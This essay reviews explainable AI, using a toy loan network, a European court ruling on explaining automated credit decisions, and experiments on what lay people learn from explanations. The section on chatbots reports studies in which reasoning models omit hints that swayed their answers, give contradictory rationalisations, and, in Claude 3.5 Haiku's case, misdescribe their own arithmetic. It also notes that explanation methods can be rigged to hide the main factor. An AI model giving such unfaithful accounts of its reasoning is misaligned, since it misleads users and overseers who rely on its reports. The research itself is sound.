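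They also consider it morally wrong to win people's trust with a simplified account of a complicated system when those people can't understand where the account falls short, and worse if the account is designed to hide undesirable features of the system. They cite a warning from the researcher Herman that people tend to prefer simple explanations, so developers who rely on people's judgements of explanations may build systems that persuade without informing. They propose letting people ask for more detail, and judging a method of explanation by how well it does at every level of detail, from the simplest to the most complete.

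Their rule, read strictly, seems impossible to meet, since anyone who fully understood where the leaflet failed would not need it. But people can know that a sentence has limits without knowing everything beyond them. The bank could add, "This may not apply if you owe more than you earn." That warning is vague, and it puts off some people to whom the advice does apply, but it covers every exception in 11 words. Somebody at the bank must know where the exceptions are to write it, though. Finding them takes a few minutes of algebra for a network with two hidden units. For a large network, the bank might have to print the leaflet without knowing whom it misled.

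### Useful falsehoods

The philosopher Will Fleisher thinks critics make too much of such inaccuracies. His *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) replies to the charge that after-the-fact explanations of a black box are mere rationalisations. Rudin makes a version of this charge, and Babic and colleagues call the apparent benefit of such explanations "fool's gold". On Fleisher's account, they argue that the explanation comes from a model that works differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it, and that an explanation with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. They conclude that after-the-fact explanations don't provide significant understanding.

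Fleisher accepts that the explanations have both faults but denies that the conclusion follows, because successful scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and had no effect on one another, though real molecules do take up space and affect one another. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation. Biologists use a more extreme idealisation to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex. Both assumptions are false of real bats, but they remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see how sharing can benefit a bat in the long run.

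His main example from AI is LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. To explain why a network refused a loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, with more income in one and less debt in another, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application. The largest numbers in the linear model indicate which facts mattered most. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a network which distinguished wolves from huskies was responding to the snow in the background. The linear model was a false account of how the network calculated, but people learned something true and important about the network from it.

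According to Fleisher, LIME's falsehoods have the same benefits as the physicists'. They make the model simple enough to follow, mark unimportant facts by giving them a value of zero, and direct attention to small changes, which borrowers are more likely to be able to make than large ones. These benefits are real, and his argument defeats the claim that an unfaithful explanation can never produce understanding. He concedes that it doesn't show that today's methods usually succeed. Methods often disagree about which facts mattered, and people can deliberately fool some of them.

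Physicists can rely on the gas law partly because they know where it fails. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure within half a per cent of the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of molecules. For the same gas at the same temperature in a half-litre container, the law gives a pressure about 25% higher than the van der Waals equation does. Physicists expect this larger gap because molecules affect one another more when they are crowded together.

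The loan network shows how a correct explanation can mislead someone who doesn't know where it applies. For small changes to the application of a woman who earns 50,000 and owes 40,000, the network's score is exactly 1 + 1.5 x1 − 2.5 x2, so a method like LIME could describe her case perfectly. If the man who earns 5,000 and owes 20,000 used her formula, he would conclude that paying off 10,000 would raise his chance from 4% to 32%. His chance is actually 27% whether or not he pays it off, but he couldn't tell from the formula that it doesn't apply to him.

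Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes this objection in general terms. She agrees with Fleisher that explanations of AI are idealisations, but says that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. Many people who receive explanations of AI don't know how machine learning works in any detail, so even a good idealisation can fail for them.

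Sullivan's example of a bad idealisation comes from the Netherlands. In 2021 the national health institute modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, farmers got too much of the blame, and the institute later dropped the assumption. The gas law contains falsehoods too, so a falsehood alone does not make a model bad. Sullivan draws on the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealisation of this type may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The Dutch model failed this test because the distance that road pollution travels makes a large difference to who is responsible.

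Sullivan turns this principle into tests that researchers could run on explanations of AI. One requires the explanation to give the same answer as the original model for every input. The lending rule passes this test for the loan network, but large networks are harder to match. In a 2019 study that Sullivan cites, the best method matched the original model's answers about 85% of the time. Another test checks a single decision. Researchers remove the facts that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same.

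Suppose the officer tells the refused applicant, "We refused you because of your debts," which implies that her income didn't matter. This is inaccurate, because she would have got the loan with the same debts and an income of 50,000. The officer could give a better explanation to the man who earns 5,000 by saying, "We refused you because you earn less than 6,667." His debts are irrelevant, because the network would refuse him even if he owed nothing. That explanation is short and exact, and it applies to everyone with an income as low as his. It may therefore be possible to give an account in words that is true to the mathematics for some applicants but not others, even for the same network.

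Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this second test to real methods. But researchers have made LIME and SHAP hide the factor that mattered most to a decision, which suggests that these methods don't reliably pass the test. Sullivan also points out that counterfactual explanations can't be false about the single case they describe, but are still idealisations because somebody has to choose a few counterfactuals from a great many.

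The objection about audiences is strong but not conclusive, and one of Sullivan's own examples counts against it. The map of the London Underground distorts the layout of the tunnels by straightening them, yet millions of people with no knowledge of cartography use it successfully. They learn its limits by travelling. Someone who takes a train between two stations a few minutes' walk apart finds out the same day that they could have walked. A borrower who acts on a misleading explanation may spend years paying off a debt before she finds out, and even then she won't know whether the explanation was wrong or the bank had changed its model. She has no easy way to test the explanation, and a degree in machine learning wouldn't give her one.

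Fleisher himself sets a stricter standard for people who are refused a loan. He thinks they are owed the moral reasons for their treatment, which he distinguishes from an understanding of why the model gave its answer. If the bank tells a borrower that it refused her because of a low income, he writes, it had better be true that her income drove the decision. Although a physics student can learn a great deal from a slightly false law, a borrower who is given a false reason has not received the reason for her refusal.

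### Ten euros a month

European judges have had to decide how far companies must meet both demands. An Austrian mobile phone operator, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman called CK in court papers. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more. It lost in 2019, but the City of Vienna then declined to enforce the order, saying the company had already told her enough. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

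In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if the calculation is complex. A complex mathematical formula doesn't satisfy this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

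Under this ruling, a bank couldn't satisfy the refused applicant by giving her the loan network's nine numbers or by walking her through the arithmetic that leads to 12%, though Gilpin and colleagues would call both explanations complete. The bank also couldn't give her a pleasant story about its values, because the Court requires the principles the company actually applied. The explanation must therefore be both readable and faithful, and the company has to deal with the tension between the two.

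The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and even the owner of a very large network can produce one by running the network again with different data. "Owing 10,000 less would have got you the loan" might therefore be enough in law. The applicant would learn what to change but little about the procedure, since two banks with quite different networks could both truthfully say this.

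Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like this.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 provides a related right for people affected by significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This can help when an official makes the decision with a model's advice, which the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't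 already provide the same right.

Under the original Act, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue about when it starts to apply. In practice, a borrower may have to wait until the high-risk rules apply before she can rely on it.

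### Passing on what nobody at the counter can check

CK's case also shows that an explanation can satisfy officials and still be wrong. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment the phone company received treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The City of Vienna had accepted the information given to her as adequate, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that it was false.

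The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company would have to disclose. He listed the data the company had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

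The loan network shows why a person needs other people's scores. Suppose the officer tells the refused applicant that the bank gives income and debts equal weight. She earns 30,000, owes 30,000 and has a 12% chance, which is consistent with what he said. Then she learns that someone who earns 20,000 and owes 20,000 has a 27% chance. If the network gave income and debts equal weight, the two would cancel for both applicants, who would then have the same chance. This one other case is enough to show that the officer's statement is false.

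The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the real assessment had reached its result and why that result differed from what CK had been told. It did not require that she be able to verify the explanation herself. The Vienna court had warned that without such a check, companies could give people incorrect information. A regulator with access to the model can check the explanation, but only if somebody complains, and a person who receives a plausible explanation has little reason to.

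Explainers are often no better placed than CK. A loan officer usually receives a list of reasons from the lender's software and reads it to the applicant. He may be sincere and know his customers well, but have no way to check whether the reasons match the calculation. Neither Gilpin and colleagues' warning about deliberate persuasion nor Wachter and colleagues' idea of making lenders pay for false statements would help him check.

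Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but that doesn't make the explanation easier to check. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a textbook account of how it added 36 and 59 that did not match its computation. This could have been an isolated mistake. Other researchers have tried to measure how often such accounts leave out what influenced an answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other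 cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

These figures measure what the models omitted under one kind of pressure, so they don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's explanations were false. A model can also follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models had to work through a hint in writing before they could use it, they almost always revealed that they had used it. Written reasoning therefore seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. Reasons requested for a quick answer are riskier to trust, and these are what a puzzled customer or a teacher is likely to ask for.

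One way to check a model's stated reasoning requires no access to its internals. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and, separately, whether it is shorter. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one argument in such a pair must be a rationalisation. This happened systematically in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates may be different now. A loan officer or teacher could still use the method to catch a model that contradicts itself, though it would miss one that gave the same wrong reason every time.

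## What non-specialists learn from explanations in experiments

A customer can get a true explanation from a bank and still learn nothing about its model. Researchers can check what she learned by asking her how well she understands the model (perceived understanding) or by scoring her on questions or tasks about it (measured understanding). Some experiments record only one of these, and people who feel they understand more don't always score higher.

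### Better than the examples alone

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed judging machines partly by how well they teach. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three grades of learner. A weak learner improves its predictions as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also conveys those rules to people in a form that measurably improves their performance. *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that later definitions of machine learning tended to mention only accuracy, which was easier to measure than comprehensibility.

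Michie's top grade requires a comparison between two groups of people. Suppose a bank shows both groups 20 of the loan network's past decisions. One group also reads that the network counts what would be left of a person's income after paying off all debts, and marks people down for owing more than 20,000. The bank then takes everything away and asks both groups to predict the decisions on new applicants. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, define the effect of the explanation as:

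effect = average score with the explanation − average score from the examples alone

If the group with the explanation gets 85% right and the group without it gets 70%, the effect is 15 percentage points. The second group is essential because people can learn a lot from examples alone. The chess champions who studied AlphaZero's moves were not compared with such a group, so their gains are hard to interpret.

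Muggleton's team ran the first experiment in which a machine met the standard. Their system used inductive logic programming, which learns rules from examples and writes them as short logical statements. For instance, such a system could learn from a family tree that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, participants could not reliably work out a relational concept like this from the training examples, but they could apply the system's definition of it to new cases.

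The experiment measured understanding, and it shows that people can learn from a machine something they had failed to learn from its data. The result is less encouraging for neural networks. A logic program consists of its rules, so anyone who learns the rules has learned the model, and there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to it. Most neural networks don't reach even Michie's middle grade, because they store what they have learned as weights rather than as explicit rules.

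Logical rules don't always help people either. In a later study of people learning a game, machine-learned explanations helped in some cases and did harm in others. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations that take more effort to understand than solving the problem unaided. For example, a page about carrying digits would slow down an adult adding 7 and 8.

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and Muggleton, 2022) found that people understood more when they met concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some participants rediscovered merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and then merges them. To merge 2, 5, 9 with 3, 4, 8, a person only has to keep comparing the two numbers at the front and taking the smaller one. Participants who also received machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies and performed better. These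 measured results fit Yudkowsky's advice that an explainer should go back several steps instead of just one.

### One faulty gate

In Muggleton's experiment, the logical rules were the explanation. For the later studies of games and sorting, experts wrote templates that turned the rules into explanations. Writing templates is slow, and experts have to write new ones for every subject, so Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could write the explanations instead.

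They taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit. The current passes through several gates on its way to a lightbulb, one gate is broken, and the bulb is off. A person can connect extra power at some point in the circuit. If the bulb lights up, the fault lies before that point, and otherwise it lies elsewhere. The best test splits the suspect gates as evenly as possible, and the information it gives, in bits, is:

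information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of suspects on the smaller side of the split. With eight suspects, the possibilities are:

| Suspects on each side | Information in bits |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 |

A participant's score on each problem was the information their chosen test provided, divided by the most any available test could provide.

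A computer learned the strategy as a logic program, and several language models turned it into plain English. Three language models then graded these explanations. The researchers checked the top quarter by hand and found that some contained a serious error because they ignored how the circuit was connected.

The team recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the results of 144. All of them practised on circuits and saw feedback. Of these, 62 also read the language models' explanations, 42 also read short explanations by an expert, and 40 read no explanation. Everyone then attempted 15 problems, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list problems call for the same strategy as the circuits, so they showed whether people could transfer what they had learned.

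In the analysis the researchers had planned, the three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem, so neither the language models nor the expert improved on practice alone. The researchers later looked at only the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. In this subset, readers of the expert's explanations beat both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation, a large difference. But each group had only about 19 people, a single problem is a poor measure of ability, and the researchers tried several such divisions. This result is a reason to run another experiment, not evidence that short explanations work.

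The language models failed at grading explanations. They rated their own kind of explanation above the expert-written templates from earlier experiments, even though those templates had helped people learn. They criticised the templates for lacking depth and context. Kim and colleagues suggested using language models as stand-ins for human listeners while developing explanations, but here they would have chosen the wrong texts. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may be better judges, but that would have to be tested with people.

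### Seeing the formula

People can learn a good strategy from a machine without learning how the machine would treat them. To study the second kind of learning, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, gave 199 people various explanations of a university admissions algorithm. Some explanations were "white-box", showing the algorithm's inner workings, while others showed only its inputs and outputs. Some were static pages, and others let people change an applicant's details and see the result.

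The researchers recorded both how well people understood the model and how well they thought they understood it. White-box and interactive explanations each improved people's comprehension. Interactive explanations improved it more, but people took longer over them. The extra time matters for an online service that wants customers to finish a form, but it probably matters little to somebody whose place at university is at stake.

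An interactive page is similar to the automated service that Wachter and colleagues proposed for people who were refused loans. With either one, users learn only about the combinations they think to try.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports much larger experiments, with 3,800 participants. People saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many facts they used and whether their workings were visible. The researchers assigned people to the versions at random, so differences in behavior must have come from the presentation or from chance. They measured people's understanding and how well they used the predictions.

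People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, which supports Rudin's claim that people can understand simple models. But they were no better at following the model's predictions when it was right. People who could see its workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

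A made-up example suggests how this could happen. Suppose a model prices flats at 3,000 per square metre plus 10,000 per room. It values a two-room flat of 60 square metres at 200,000, but the flat has no roof. Someone who sees only the price may think of the missing roof at once, while someone who also sees the formula may check the multiplication, find it correct and accept the price.

This finding counts against Rudin's expectation that readable models make errors easier to catch, but it doesn't refute it, because her best evidence concerns a different situation. The doctors who found the asthma rule knew a great deal about pneumonia and examined the whole model before anyone used it, whereas the participants had to judge one prediction after another. A hospital might therefore do well to have its doctors read the model beforehand but not show them the formula when they see a patient.

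### A hundred comments in twenty minutes

If understanding depended mainly on training, people with more experience of AI should learn more from the same explanation. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference among 149 people recruited through Prolific. The participants imagined working for a social media company and having 20 minutes to check up to 100 comments that a neural network had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the method LIME highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the label and gave each a weight.

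One comment complained that political correctness had made "bastard" an unacceptable word. LIME gave that word a weight of 0.829 towards the label "toxic", while the next most important word had 0.030. Anyone can see from these weights that the network's label depended mainly on the word itself and little on what the writer was saying about it.

Afterwards, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered 12 questions worth up to 15 points. The correlation between their ratings and their scores was 0.014, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 149 participants, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.17, but not strong. Trust in the system correlated weakly with participants' ratings of their own understanding (0.20) and hardly at all with their scores (0.03).

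That result counts against judging explanations by asking people whether they understood. The scores were fairly good. The study's regression predicts about 11 out of 15 for a typical 36-year-old participant. But some questions were about the interface rather than the network, and nobody did the task without explanations, so we can't tell from the scores how much the explanations helped.

Experience with AI made no detectable difference to the scores, but people 30 years older scored about 2 points lower on average. One personality trait, openness to new ideas, was also linked to lower scores, which is surprising. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that companies may gain little by tailoring explanations to each user's personality.

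The study compared people who knew little about AI with people who knew slightly more, and it included no specialists, so it doesn't show that training is useless. Participants rated their own experience on a scale from 0 to 10. Almost everyone was between 1 and 4, and nobody was above 6. Within that range, the results are compatible with an advantage of up to about one point for the most experienced.

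Researchers could test this directly by giving half the participants, chosen at random, an hour's lesson on weights, training and what LIME calculates, and the other half an hour's lesson on something unrelated. Both groups would then see the same explanations and answer the same questions. Scores in Nimmo's study varied by about 2.7 points around their average, so researchers would need nearly 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point gain. If the lesson made no difference, defenders of the training view could still argue that an hour is too short to stand in for several years of training. A large gain would be more informative, because it would suggest that banks and schools could close part of the gap with a short, inexpensive lesson.

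### Digits in an unfamiliar script

Explanations can also show examples, with no numbers or text to interpret. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this with a neural network that reads handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. The 98 participants, all native English speakers, judged whether the network had read each of 36 digits correctly. It had misread half of them. To help participants decide, the screen showed three other examples of the digit the network had chosen.

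One group saw the examples that the network treated as most similar to the digit in question. If the network had misread a sloppy 4 as a 6, these would be the sixes that looked most like that 4, which made the mistake look reasonable. The other group saw examples closer to a typical 6. The method for selecting these built an average image of each digit, identified which parts of the image mattered most to the network, and compared candidates with the average in those parts.

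| | Most similar examples | More typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Rated helpfulness when the network was wrong (out of 5) | 3.27 | 3.11 |

The remaining judgements were presumably neutral, since people answered on a five-point scale. An improvement of five percentage points amounts to fewer than two of 36 digits, but the people who improved also worked faster. They could not read the script and needed no knowledge of machine learning.

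The people who benefited didn't notice, however. The two groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and satisfaction, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. A company that relied on those ratings would have no reason to prefer the better method. Ford and Keane see this as an advantage because people became better at catching errors without coming to trust a system they didn't fully understand any more than before.

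The study had no group without examples, so it shows only that one kind of example was more useful than the other. It also measured how well people could spot the network's mistakes, not whether they knew why the network made them. The typical examples were arguably the less faithful explanation, because they were further from the digit by the network's own measure of similarity. They helped because they showed people what a 6 normally looks like, so people could see that the digit in front of them was something else.

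In most real systems, mistakes are much rarer than one in two. If a network misread one digit in fifty, a person might check a long run of correct answers and stop looking carefully, with or without good examples. The gain in this experiment may therefore not carry over to an office where people check answers all day.

### A third of a point

Language models can write an explanation of any chart in seconds, and people like the results. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts that explained models for tasks such as assessing credit risk and finding faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once on its own and once with a text by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. They rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model in the chart and how much they trusted its prediction.

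With the text, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, as if about one rating in three had risen by one point. Perceived trust rose by 0.26 points. Both ratings rose for all seven charts. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but their gains were almost the same as those of the full group. An earlier study of 63 people, which used texts by an older model, GPT-4o, found slightly larger gains.

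The experiment did not test participants' understanding of the models, so it measured only how well they felt they understood them. The researchers say the texts may have helped people understand, or may only have sounded logical and created an illusion of understanding. Several details of the study make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to end by saying how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its text about circuit boards said that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This might reasonably increase a reader's trust in the model the chart explains without improving their understanding of it. Perceived understanding also rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points.

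That text was about 200 words long, yet across the study people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text saved them time on the chart or many of them skimmed it. Participants who said they seldom used tools for explaining AI gained most, which would be good news for non-specialists if the gains were real. But 59% of the sample said they used such tools at least once a week, which is surprisingly high for the general public, and some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

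People often overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as a zip, and then to write out step by step how each one worked. Afterward, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

Explanations of AI can also lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues studied people without technical training who used explanations of a model's individual decisions. Participants became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it. The ratings still measured perceived understanding, but participants gave the later ones after finding out what they could and couldn't answer.

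The loan network shows how the illusion could arise. A customer who reads in the leaflet that "Paying off debt raises your chance" may feel that she understands the model, and nothing in the sentence suggests that anything is missing. If the bank then asks her about one of the low earners to whom the sentence doesn't apply, she will probably give the wrong answer. Truss and colleagues don't report asking their participants such a question, so the participants' ratings might have fallen if they had been asked one.

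The texts may still have taught people something. Nimmo's near-zero correlation is across different people, and a confident person may score no better than a modest one. Truss and colleagues instead compared each person's ratings with and without the text, and a good text could raise both a person's confidence and her score. A few questions after each chart would have shown whether people learned from the texts. The researchers recommend comprehension checks and tests of whether people can detect errors, especially where the stakes are high.

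### From short sessions to chatbots

Most of these experiments used models far simpler than the chatbots people now ask for advice. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, found that most studies used simple models and that few had tested explanations of complex ones on non-experts. Nimmo's team and Ford and Keane have since used neural networks, but those networks only choose between a few labels. People can learn to predict whether such a network will label a comment toxic, but they can't be expected to predict a chatbot's next paragraph. Researchers studying chatbots therefore have to ask people to predict something narrower, such as whether the chatbot will change a correct answer when the user objects.

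The truth of an explanation matters more for language models than for logic programs. A participant who learns a logic program's rule perfectly will predict the program perfectly. A participant who learned Claude 3.5 Haiku's own account of how it adds would know the method taught in schools, which is not the method the model used. She could get full marks in a quiz about the explanation and still have a false idea of the model. Researchers who test explanations of language models therefore have to mark answers against what the model does, not against the explanation.

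Nimmo's participants also spent only about half an hour on the whole study, whereas many people have used chatbots for months and have seen far more examples than any experiment provides. By Michie's standard, an explanation of a chatbot would have to improve on what these users had already worked out. That is harder than improving on a few minutes of practice, unless the users, like the participants in Muggleton's experiment, have failed to find the pattern on their own. What they learn may also go out of date when the company replaces the model.

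The findings about readers seem likelier to carry over than the findings about models. Too much detail can distract a person whether it describes a price formula or a language model. People may be even more prone to mistake a fluent answer for a good explanation when a chatbot replies to their own questions. The sizes of the gains are much less certain, because an extra two digits in 36 is almost no guide to how much a teacher's class would learn about a chatbot.

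Researchers could still make Michie's comparison with a language model. They could show two groups the same set of sums that Haiku got right and wrong, and tell only one group what Lindsey and colleagues found about how it adds. Both groups would then predict Haiku's mistakes on new sums, such as whether it is more likely to answer 85 or 94 to 36 plus 59. The researchers could run Haiku on many such sums and count how often each group had predicted its mistakes.
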